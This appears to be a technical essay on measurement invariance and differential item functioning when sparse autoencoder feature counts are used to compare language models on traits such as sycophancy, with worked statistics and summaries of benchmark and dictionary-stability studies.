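Tests often fail at the scalar step. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate men and women filling in a questionnaire, then checked whether the scale worked the same way for both. The comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.954 for the configural model, 0.953 with equal loadings (the metric step) and 0.932 with equal intercepts as well (the scalar step). A common rule treats a drop of more than 0.01 as evidence against the stricter model. By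 that rule, the scale passed the metric step but failed the scalar step, so a difference between the average scores of the simulated men and women could come from the questions rather than the trait.

### Why yes-or-no data need extra rules

A yes-or-no item contains less information than a graded one, and that makes the steps harder to separate. Suppose each feature has an underlying strength $\lambda_j\theta - \tau_j$ plus noise, and it fires when the total is above zero. If the noise has a spread $s_g$ that depends on the model, then

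$$a_{jg} = \frac{\lambda_j}{s_g}, \qquad b_{jg} = \frac{\tau_j}{s_g}$$

Doubling the noise halves both $a$ and $b$. This gives the flatter-slope case in the first table, where A has $a=2$ and $b=2$ and B has $a=1$ and $b=1$. The data cannot show whether the feature has a weaker link to the trait in B's text or the same link with more noise.

The analyst therefore has to fix some quantities by assumption before estimating the others. Millsap and Yun-Tein set out rules for this in *Assessing Factorial Invariance in Ordered-Categorical Measures* (2004). Wu and Estabrook showed in 2016 that assumptions which make no difference in the loosest model can become restrictions once the analyst requires slopes or offsets to be equal, so two analysts who choose different assumptions could reach different conclusions from the same data. For ordered categories, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large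 language model research in psychology* (2025) gives equal thresholds as the condition for comparing groups.

Unlike a survey that records only "yes" or "no", a sparse autoencoder gives a feature's actual value before the evaluator applies the threshold $\delta$. Evaluators could therefore repeat the test at several thresholds to see whether an apparent difference depends on the cutoff. Treating the values as ordinary continuous scores would be riskier, because most of them are exactly zero.

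### Anchor features

The trait also has no natural zero point, and this causes a more serious problem. Suppose every feature needs more of the trait to fire on B's text, so that $b_{jB} = b_{jA} + a_j c$ for some constant $c$. Then

$$a_j\theta - b_{jB} = a_j(\theta - c) - b_{jA}$$

A response from B with trait level $\theta$ produces the same pattern of firings as a response from A with level $\theta - c$. A bias shared by all the features therefore cannot be distinguished from B having less of the trait, however many responses we collect.

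To get around this, psychometricians use anchors, which are items they have good reason to believe work the same way in every group. The anchors put the groups on a common scale, which the analyst uses to test the other items. An evaluator tallying features could look for anchors by measuring each feature's error rates on labeled responses from every model. One anchor is enough in principle, but then every conclusion depends on it.

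If the anchor features relate to the trait in the same way across models but some other features don't, the measure has partial invariance. The evaluator can fit a statistical model that gives the unequal features separate slopes and offsets for each AI model, keeps the rest equal, and estimates average trait levels. These estimates are comparable, but raw counts aren't, because they include every firing of a biased feature without adjusting for the bias. Using a simple count requires dropping the unequal features, which may leave part of the trait unmeasured.

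Without labels, analysts often find anchors by purification. They match the groups on the total score, flag the items that differ, remove them from the total and repeat. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and a feature that works as an anchor for one pair may fail for another. The alignment method was developed for comparisons of many groups. It starts by fitting the curve separately for each model, with the average trait level set to 0 and its spread set to 1. Let $a^*_{jg}$ and $b^*_{jg}$ be the results. Giving model $g$ an average of $\mu_g$ and a spread of $\sigma_g$ changes them to

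$$a_{jg} = \frac{a^*_{jg}}{\sigma_g}, \qquad b_{jg} = b^*_{jg} + \frac{a^*_{jg}\,\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

without changing any predicted firing rate. The method keeps one model's average and spread fixed and chooses the others to make the features look as similar as possible across models. In a simple form, it minimizes

$$\sum_j \sum_{g<h} \left[ f(a_{jg} - a_{jh}) + f(b_{jg} - b_{jh}) \right], \qquad f(x) \approx \sqrt{|x|}$$

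The square root penalizes a few large differences less than many small ones. One difference of 1 has a penalty of 1, while four differences of 0.25 have a total penalty of 2. The method therefore tends to produce solutions in which a few features are clearly unequal and the others are nearly equal. Like purification, it can be badly wrong when most of the features share a bias.

### A Mantel–Haenszel test

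The Mantel–Haenszel test, which comes from biostatistics, checks one item at a time without fitting a curve. The analyst sorts cases into strata, groups with the same level of the trait, and compares the item's rates within each one. In this invented example, people have judged whether each of 500 responses from two models contains flattery, and the evaluator wants to know whether a praise feature appears equally often in both models' responses when the flattery judgment is the same.

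| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses without the trait | 400 | 400 |
| Feature fires on them | 20 (5%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Responses with the trait | 100 | 100 |
| Feature fires on them | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Feature fires on all 500 | 100 (20%) | 60 (12%) |

Models A and B each flatter in 100 of 500 responses, but the feature fires on 20 percent of A's responses and 12 percent of B's. It therefore adds 0.20 to A's mean count $M$ and 0.12 to B's.

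Within stratum $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of responses on which the feature fires, $A'_k$ and $B'_k$ the numbers on which it doesn't, and $T_k$ the total. The common odds ratio is

$$\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k A_k B'_k / T_k}{\sum_k A'_k B_k / T_k} = \frac{20 \cdot 390/800 + 80 \cdot 50/200}{380 \cdot 10/800 + 20 \cdot 50/200} = \frac{29.75}{9.75} \approx 3.05$$

At the same level of the trait, the odds that the feature fires are about three times as high for A's text as for B's. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

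The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces American standardized tests, converts this ratio to a scale called delta:

$$\Delta_{MH} = -2.35 \ln(\alpha_{MH}) \approx -2.62$$

The negative sign means that the feature fires more readily on the text of A, the reference group. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) describes the usual convention, in which a delta is negligible if its absolute value is below 1, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large at 1.5 or more. The praise feature is well past the boundary for a large effect, where an item with a 50 percent rate in the reference group has a rate of about 35 percent in the other group.

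A large effect could still be chance in a small sample. If the feature treated the models equally, A would be expected to account for half of the 30 firings without the trait and half of the 130 with it, or 80 in total. It accounts for 100. The standard deviation of that number is about 4.3, and the test statistic, after a small correction for counting in whole numbers, is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|100 - 80| - 0.5)^2}{18.66} \approx 20.4$$

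which corresponds to a p-value below 0.00001. The effect is both large and very unlikely to be chance. Cichrová and colleagues recommend looking at both, because a test with enough cases will flag differences too small to matter. With tens of thousands of responses per model, nearly every feature might be significantly unequal.

The common ratio is an average, so it can hide non-uniform DIF. In the example, the odds ratio is 2.05 without the trait and 4.00 with it, a difference that chance could explain (p is about 0.19). The flatter-slope feature from the earlier table is a worse case. If the strata were trait levels 0 and 2, with equal numbers of responses from each model at both levels, its two odds ratios would cancel and the common ratio would be exactly 1. Logistic regression can detect this, because it can include a term for whether the gap between the models changes with the trait:

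$$\ln\frac{P(F_{jr}=1)}{1-P(F_{jr}=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta_r + \beta_2 G_r + \beta_3\,\theta_r G_r$$

$G_r$ is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. A nonzero $\beta_2$ with $\beta_3 = 0$ indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero $\beta_3$ indicates non-uniform DIF.

Comparing 50 features across 45 pairs of models takes 2,250 tests, and about 112 of them would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if every feature were fair. Stewart and colleagues handled this problem by simulating 5,000 sets of results without any DIF and flagging an item only if its value was more extreme than the largest value in 95 percent of the simulations.

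### What to match on

The test is only as accurate as the trait levels used for matching. For exams, analysts usually match students on their total scores. The equivalent for features is to match on the tally itself. This requires no extra measurement, but it is circular because the tally includes the features being tested.

For example, suppose a tally has ten features that are equally informative about a trait. At the same level of the trait, eight of them fire more readily on A's text, with log odds higher by 1, and the other two are fair. Matching on the tally measures each feature's shift relative to roughly the average of the other nine. Seven of the nine features compared with a biased feature are also biased, so its shift appears to be about $1 - 7/9 = 0.22$. A fair feature is compared with eight biased ones, so its shift appears to be about $0 - 8/9 = -0.89$. On the delta scale these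 shifts are about 0.5 and 2.1 in absolute value. The test would therefore classify the bias as negligible in the eight biased features and large in the two fair ones, and purification would remove the two fair features.

This situation is more likely with features than with exam questions, because a long response or an unfamiliar style can raise the firing rates of many features at once. Personality tests of language models have a similar problem, because the models tend to agree with any statement. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of three models in which this tendency shifted answers by up to 1.5 points on the test's scale.

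Researchers could detect this tendency because the test contains statements that point in opposite directions, and the models agreed with both. A feature count could include a similar check. To measure sycophancy, for example, an evaluator might also count features for disagreement and correction, which should fire less in a sycophantic model. If features for both agreement and disagreement fire more often on one model's text, its length or style is a more likely explanation than sycophancy.

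An outside judge avoids the circularity, but its errors can create false DIF. Suppose a fair feature fires on 80 percent of flattering responses and 5 percent of others from both models, and each model again flatters in 100 of 500 responses. A judge model labels all of A's flattering responses correctly but only half of B's, perhaps because B's flattery is subtler, and it puts B's other 50 in the non-flattering stratum.

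| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to have the trait | 100 | 50 |
| Feature fires on them | 80 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Judged not to have the trait | 400 | 450 |
| Feature fires on them | 20 (5%) | 60 (13%) |

The common odds ratio is now 0.45 and delta is 1.87, so the feature appears to have a large and statistically significant bias toward B when it has none. The judge caused this error, but the table doesn't show that. Human labels on a sample of responses from each model would reveal the problem, provided the labelers don't know which model wrote each response.

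Two strata, "present" and "absent", may also be too few. If both models flatter equally often but A's flattery is more extravagant, a good feature should fire more often on A's flattering responses. The test would count this difference as bias because it matches responses only on whether they contain flattery. Grading flattery on a five-level scale would reduce the problem, though each stratum would then contain fewer responses.

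Finally, the standard test treats responses as independent, and they rarely are. Suppose each model's 500 responses are five samples for each of 100 prompts, and responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect, which approximates the loss of information, is $1 + (5-1)\times 0.5 = 3$. The 500 responses then carry about as much information as 167 independent ones, and the test statistic falls from 20.4 to about 6.8, with a p-value near 0.009. That is weak evidence when it is one of 2,250 tests. It is better to resample whole prompts, keeping all the responses to each prompt together, and measure how much the odds ratio varies.

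A p-value can change greatly when a test accounts for dependence between benchmark questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026), a psychometric audit of a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, tested whether the complexity of a question's text is related to its difficulty in the same way in science and non-science subjects. Treating all 14,042 questions as independent gave a p-value of about $10^{-25}$. Resampling to account for the questions coming from only 57 subjects raised the p-value for the same joint test to 0.060.

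### What invariance tests have found in benchmarks

Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody should assume invariance between language models. MMLU has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry, so a model trained further on legal text could raise its average score without becoming more generally intelligent. Something similar could happen with feature counts. A developer who trains a model to stop opening with "Of course!" would stop one feature from activating without changing how readily the model endorses bad ideas.

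Audits for DIF usually find a lot of it. In a supplementary analysis, Paquin and Jain divided models into ten ability levels and ran Mantel–Haenszel tests with the Llama family as the reference. They classified 30.2 percent of MMLU questions as having moderate or large DIF for the Yi family, 42.9 percent for Mixtral and 44.9 percent for Solar. About a third of the questions (4,714 of 14,042) had negligible DIF in all three comparisons. People wrote these multiple-choice questions to test knowledge, whereas features emerge from training and are labeled afterward, so features could easily be less uniform across models.

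Translation has a similar effect. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 small models the same questions in up to 11 languages. They used the quarter of the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and tested the rest for DIF against English. On average, 48.3 percent of the tested grade-school math problems and 31.8 percent of the tested questions from a multilingual version of MMLU had significant DIF. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Swahili had the highest rate of DIF on the MMLU version, at 69 percent, and tied with Telugu for the highest on the math problems.

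The slope $a$, which measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, was even less stable across languages. On a scale from 0 (no agreement between languages) to 1 (identical rankings), the math questions scored 0.54 for difficulty and about 0.18 for slope. The slope was so unstable that Dhar and colleagues could not identify a set of anchors for testing it. An evaluator comparing models that answer in different languages might therefore be unable to establish even metric invariance.

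DIF does not always mean that an item is unfair. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on their overall HarmBench scores, 13 of the 398 prompts had significant DIF. When they matched on separate scores for direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one did. Perhaps most of the 13 prompts weren't biased, and the overall score was a poor basis for matching because it mixed different abilities. But the separate scores come from the same prompts being tested, so matching on them may have hidden real differences between the companies. The researchers leave both explanations open. They also note that models from one company are not independent cases and that the pass marks came from two judge models.

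The same study shows that two groups can differ in average score without DIF. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open models 0.507, but no prompt had significant DIF between the two groups. Similarly, a large gap between two models' feature counts is not by itself evidence that the counts are biased.

Unequal items matter for a ranking only if they change the order. Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, using five benchmarks and thousands of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They used models from half of the owners to find the questions with the least DIF between families, then scored the other owners' models on those questions only. For comparison, they drew random question sets of the same length with a similar mix of topics and difficulty.

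The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of pairs of models from different families switching places. The share was much higher among pairs that had originally been within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-ties reversed with low-DIF questions | Near-ties reversed with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
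| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

When two models were nearly tied on MMLU-Pro, their original order predicted their order on the low-DIF questions little better than a coin toss. Some of these reversals come from changing the questions rather than from differences between families, since nearly tied models in the same family also switched order more often on the low-DIF questions than on random ones. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks.

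These results are moderately encouraging for feature tallies, since a few unequal features may not erase a large gap between models. But biases can cancel out across the thousands of questions in a benchmark, and this is much less likely in a tally of 20 or 50 features. If the features share a bias from length or style, adding more of them wouldn't help.

Some researchers doubt that invariance tests are useful for language models. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls it "both trivial and irrelevant" to treat the results as indicators of a model's capability, and points out that human populations often fail the same tests. This objection is somewhat persuasive against using invariance as evidence that a model has a humanlike personality, but much less so when models are ranked by their average scores, because the ranking depends on the scores having the same meaning for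 each model. The failures in human data suggest that full invariance is too much to expect, and that evaluators should measure the differences and check whether they change the ranking.

### The missing test for features

Researchers haven't yet tested whether interpretability features measure the same trait across models. Mechanistic Validity, a website about standards of evidence in interpretability, assesses sparse autoencoder features in its *Case Study*. It lists their invariance as "not tested", even for one dictionary design trained on different subsets of data, and notes that researchers typically choose firing thresholds after seeing the results. The closest related work, such as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), examines metrics that score the quality of whole dictionaries rather than whether a given feature works equally well on text from different models.

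A first study could use existing methods. Researchers could start with one reader model, two compared models and a trait that people can judge reliably, and have annotators grade the responses without knowing which model wrote them. Randomly splitting one model's responses into two halves and comparing them would show how many features the procedure flags when there is no real difference. Researchers could then have Model B rewrite Model A's responses in its own style, check that the annotators' grades stay the same, and test the features on both versions. Since both versions would show the same amount of the trait, any feature that fired at clearly different rates would be responding to style.

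## How dictionary size, sparsity and training seed change the count

Invariance tests use a fixed list of features, but researchers could train many dictionaries for the same reader model, each with a different list. The dictionary's size, the number of features that can fire at once and the training seed can all change a model's score even when its text stays the same.

### Feature splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrow features often replace one broad one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from earlier research. A small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger one had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits in that text, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII characters.

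Suppose a feature splits perfectly into $K$ parts, so that every token on which the old feature fired now activates exactly one of the new ones. Let $F_r$ be 1 if the old feature fires in response $r$, and let $F_{kr}$ be the same for new feature $k$. Then

$$\max_k F_{kr} = F_r \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_r \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{kr} \le K F_r$$

The equation means that $P$, the share of responses with at least one firing, stays the same. The number of distinct features, $D$, rises by up to $K-1$. The mean per response, $M$, stays the same only if no response activates two of the new features. That is unlikely for base64, because a single string usually contains both letters and digits, so $M$ rises even though the new features never fire on the same token.

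Even with a shared reader model, splitting can change a ranking, because some concepts split into more features than others. In this invented example, two models each give 100 responses, and each harmful response contains one kind of harm. Model A insults the user in 30 responses and gives advice on fraud in 10. Model B insults the user in 10 and gives advice on fraud in 20. The small dictionary has one feature for each harm. The large one still has one feature for insults but has four for fraud, of which an average of 2.5 fire in each response about fraud.

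| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $P$, either dictionary | 40% | 30% |
| $M$, small dictionary | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| $M$, large dictionary | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| $D$, small dictionary | 2 | 2 |
| $D$, large dictionary | 5 | 5 |

Model A has the higher mean with the small dictionary, but Model B has the higher mean with the large one. $P$ is the safest of the three counts here, although each feature added to the group adds another chance of a false firing.

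### Feature absorption

Absorption occurs when a specific feature stops a general one from firing. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) illustrates this with a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion". But training favors using few features, and adding the L direction to the "lion" direction can reduce the number needed by one. The "lion" feature then reconstructs the whole activation alone, and the L feature does not fire.

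Researchers can measure splitting and absorption with first letters because the first letter of a word is always known. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) did this with the Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features. To find splits, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize a letter from one feature, then from two, and so on. Adding a second feature greatly improved accuracy for L, which suggests that L was split between two features, but hardly changed it for N. Absorption was more common in dictionaries that were larger or let fewer features fire.

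In a tally, absorption causes misses if the group contains the general feature but not the specific one. Let $s$ be the general feature's sensitivity without absorption, and let $\alpha_m$ be the share of model $m$'s trait-bearing responses in which specific features outside the group take over completely. The sensitivity becomes

$$s_m = s\,(1-\alpha_m)$$

Suppose two models each threaten the user in 20 percent of responses. A "threats" feature detects all of these threats except those that mention bombs, which a "bombs" feature absorbs by firing in its place. If threats that mention bombs make up 10 percent of Model A's threats and 60 percent of Model B's, the "threats" feature fires on 18 percent of A's responses and 8 percent of B's. Counting the "bombs" feature as well recovers the missed threats, but that feature probably also fires on news reports and history lessons. The evaluator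 is unlikely to notice the problem from the labels, since a label such as "bombs" doesn't mention threats. A better way to find the missing feature is to collect known threats on which the "threats" feature doesn't fire and see which features do.

### New information and finer pieces

Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary detect things that the smaller one missed altogether. To separate these from finer versions of old features, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

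In GPT-2, adding a feature whose best match in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve that dictionary's reconstruction, because the feature carried new information. Adding one with a closer match tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Leask and colleagues had to replace the matching features with these instead of adding them. If a count rises with a larger dictionary, an evaluator could use the same method to find out how much of the rise comes from newly detected behavior and how much from finer pieces of behavior the smaller dictionary already detected.

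Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in the smaller ones, which suggests that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with colored shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If each text in a set describes one colored shape and the set covers every combination, $D$ rises from 6 to 9 and $M$ falls from 2 to 1. An evaluator would also need three features instead of one to count everything blue.

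The researchers then trained a second, smaller dictionary on the directions of the first to see whether features break down further. A feature for Einstein was roughly a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that dictionaries don't reveal a unique list of smallest units, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That advice is sensible for research on a single model, but it leaves too much freedom for ranking models, because an evaluator could choose the size after seeing which model wins.

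### A fivefold difference between two dictionaries

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that the share of features they called query specialists differed greatly between models with dictionaries of different sizes. They studied how features affect attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which tokens it draws information from. Using only the weights, they calculated how a head would divide its attention among all the features in a dictionary. A feature counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 percent of its attention went to ten features. On average across layers, 53.82 percent of features were query specialists in Gemma 2 9B, which had dictionaries of 16,384 features, compared with 9.75 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, which had dictionaries of 32,768.

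Liu and Deng suggest that dictionary size is part of the reason. If both dictionaries had the same number of specialists, those specialists would make up half as large a share of the bigger one. Each feature in the bigger dictionary also competes with twice as many others for attention. Splitting could also reduce a feature's role, because if one feature with direction $x$ becomes two with directions $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, each has only a fraction of the original attention score and is less likely to pass.

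Halving Gemma's share to 26.9 percent explains only part of the gap, because that is still almost three times Llama's. About 8,800 features passed in an average Gemma layer and 3,200 in an average Llama layer, so Llama's bigger dictionary had fewer specialists in absolute numbers as well as a lower percentage. Normalization also weakens the dilution argument. The derivation leaves it out, but the experiment rescales each direction to a standard size before computing the scores. Rescaling $\alpha x$ gives the same vector as rescaling $x$, so the dilution disappears, though it could still occur if the new features point in different directions.

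Liu and Deng offer these explanations as hypotheses, along with others such as Llama relying more on attention in later layers. Their comparison can't show which are correct, because the models and the dictionary training methods differ as well as the dictionary sizes. Measuring one model with dictionaries of two sizes would isolate the effect of size. Until then, the result mainly shows that it is risky to compare models by shares of their dictionaries.

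### How many features may fire

Dictionary designers also choose a target L0, the average number of features active per token. The method they use to control L0 affects what it means for a feature to fire.

| Activation rule | When a feature fires on a token | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | Its value is above zero | Varies |
| TopK | Its value is among the $K$ largest on that token | Fixed at $K$, or fewer if values are zero |
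| BatchTopK | In training, its value is among the largest in a whole batch of tokens; afterwards, it exceeds one common threshold | Varies around an average of $K$ |
| JumpReLU | Its value exceeds a threshold learned for that feature | Varies |

Under TopK, a new concept has to displace another, so formatting can hide a trait. Suppose $K$ is 3 and the largest values on a token are 5 for "finance", 4 for "bulleted list", 3 for "politeness" and 2.5 for "flattery". The flattery feature doesn't fire. If the model had written the same sentence in an ordinary paragraph, the list feature would drop out and the flattery feature would fire instead. Under JumpReLU with a fixed threshold of 2, the flattery feature would fire in both cases. A model that uses a lot of formatting could therefore look less sycophantic under TopK than under JumpReLU. Counting over the whole response reduces the effect, since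 a feature displaced on one token may fire on another. Real dictionaries also allow 50 or more firings per token, so displacement mainly affects features with weak values.

The choice of L0 also changes what the features detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with artificial activations built from known concepts. In a small test with five concepts, of which an average of two were present at a time, a dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. When they started another dictionary from the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away from that answer. One concept tended to appear with each of the other four, and the features for those four each took on part of it. When they made that concept tend to be absent whenever the others were present, the four features took on a negative part of it instead.

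When too few features may fire, training produces features that mix concepts because they reproduce the activations more accurately than the correct features do. In a larger test with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, a dictionary limited to 5 firings had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct features under the same limit. Every feature in that dictionary mixed concepts. With a limit of 18, the dictionary also mixed concepts, but many features remained correct. Starting with too high a limit and lowering it to 11 during training still gave the correct features, while starting too low left lasting errors.

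A mixed feature can be especially misleading when researchers apply it to text from a new model. If enthusiasm and flattery usually occur together in the training text, a "flattery" feature with some enthusiasm mixed in may work well there. But it would fire too often on a chatbot that is enthusiastic but candid, and too rarely on one that flatters in a dry tone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0, so this problem may be widespread.

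They propose looking for a better L0 by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of features, because features that share mixed-in concepts point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. The true L0 for Gemma 2 2B is unknown, but the L0 that the method recommends coincided with the best performance at detecting known concepts from a few features. An evaluator could run this check before choosing a dictionary.

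Raising L0 might also reduce absorption, which is more common in sparser dictionaries. But when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of active features in a TopK dictionary, the sets of features from repeated training runs overlapped less.

### Different features from the same data

The random seed determines a dictionary's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. To compare two dictionaries, they paired each feature in one with a unique feature in the other, making the pairs as similar overall as possible. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two 131,072-feature dictionaries for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features, while two 32,768-feature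 dictionaries for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 percent.

Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one of them. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A second training run may therefore not find the same feature, even if that feature is easy to interpret.

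Agreement between dictionaries fell as they grew larger and rose with longer training. It was higher for dictionaries that used ReLU with a sparsity penalty than for TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of features were shared.

If safety features were shared at the 30 percent rate, only about 15 features on a list of 50 would have a counterpart in a second dictionary. All the models are compared on the same list, so the seed does not systematically favor any of them. But the features on a particular list may suit one model's way of writing. Collecting more responses can't reduce this uncertainty, because every response passes through the same dictionary. The evaluator would have to repeat the count with dictionaries trained from several seeds and check whether the models' ranking stays the same. The makers of the public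 Gemma Scope dictionaries told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for all of them, so those dictionaries can't be used for this check.

### Unstable features in a stable space

A feature that doesn't reappear may still correspond to something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features each for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a similar direction in about 75 percent of the other 95 dictionaries, again with a cutoff of 0.7. Most features reappeared in almost all of the other dictionaries, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Agreement was probably higher than in the Llama experiment because the model and the dictionary were smaller and because the researchers compared only decoder directions.

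The unstable features occupied similar regions of the activation space, called subspaces, in every run, but they divided those regions up differently. This matters for counting. Suppose an activation has length 1 and lies in a plane that two dictionaries both cover. One dictionary has a feature that points along the activation and another at right angles to it. The other dictionary has one feature at 45 degrees on each side of the activation.

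| | First feature | Second feature | Firings above 0.5 | Length in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dictionary 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but one has twice as many firings. The length is the same in both because it depends only on the plane. An evaluator could avoid this kind of seed dependence by measuring how much of an activation lies in a reproducible subspace instead of counting features. But the subspaces in the experiment were far too large to represent a single trait. By the researchers' measure, the unstable features took up about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones.

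An evaluator could perhaps leave out the unstable features. They fired on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features, and many responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their labels, compared with 11.3 percent for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency.

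Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries. This helps anyone who wants a repeatable list of features, at least in a model as small as GPT-2. It may not help much with rare harms, because a feature that fires on one kind of dangerous request would rarely fire, and features that rarely fire are less likely to reappear.

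### More safety features from the same prompts

Retraining a dictionary can change the count even when its size stays the same. Li, Yu and colleagues took a public dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further on an equal mix of safety-related and general text, keeping the number of features fixed. They had found 54,390 safety features for TRIDENT-Edge, a collection of prompts for safety training, with the original dictionary. With the retrained one, they found 58,729, an increase of 8 percent.

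Both totals count every feature that fired more often on safety prompts than on general ones, however small the difference, so they don't show that either dictionary has more than 50,000 features about danger. The original total of 54,390 is 41 percent of the whole dictionary and 70 percent of the features that fired on TRIDENT-Edge at all. A language model classified only 7,509 of them as related to safety, based on their labels. Even among the 50 features with the largest differences, the researchers marked ten, including one about pedicures, as generic.

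The increase of 4,339 is the net result of a larger turnover. The researchers report that 11,776 of the adapted dictionary's safety features have numbers that were not in the original set, so 7,437 of the original numbers dropped out. A feature that kept its number didn't necessarily keep its meaning, since the average cosine similarity between old and new directions was 0.73. The researchers also set a new firing threshold after the extra training, which could have changed the count by itself.

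Some of the new features seem useful, including one for the "layering" stage of money laundering and one for prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona called DAN. The adapted dictionary also explained 84 percent of the variance in activations on safety text, up from 73 percent. But more safety features didn't consistently lead to better training data. On a 100-point scale that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, one model's score rose from 87.09 to 87.97 after training on the new selection, while another's fell from 82.32 to 79.39.

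Both counts used the same prompts, so the 8 percent difference is not evidence about any model's behavior. An evaluator who updated a dictionary between two rounds of testing could easily mistake such a difference for a change in the models.

### Description length as a common unit

If the number of features depends on the dictionary, a fairer score might use a unit that does not. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging a dictionary by how briefly it can describe an activation. To send an activation to someone who already has the dictionary, it is enough to say which features are active and how strongly. With $D_{dict}$ features in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each value, this takes at most about

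$$\text{bits per token} = L_0\,(B + \log_2 D_{dict})$$

A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy, but identifying each one takes more bits. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 active features and 7 bits per value, the description takes about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. The published figure for that dictionary is 13,993 bits, but the published formula gives about 2,006. The higher figure seems to come from multiplying two terms that should be added. With either figure, the 25,000-feature dictionary gives the shortest description of the three.

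Description length can decide whether a split is worthwhile. Suppose concepts A and B are each present in 10 percent of cases. A dictionary could have one feature for each, or it could have three, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second design has fewer active features on average, so a rule that rewards only sparsity would always choose it. Under description length, the better design depends on how often A and B occur together.

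| Cases with both A and B | Bits with two features | Bits with three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% (strongly linked) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

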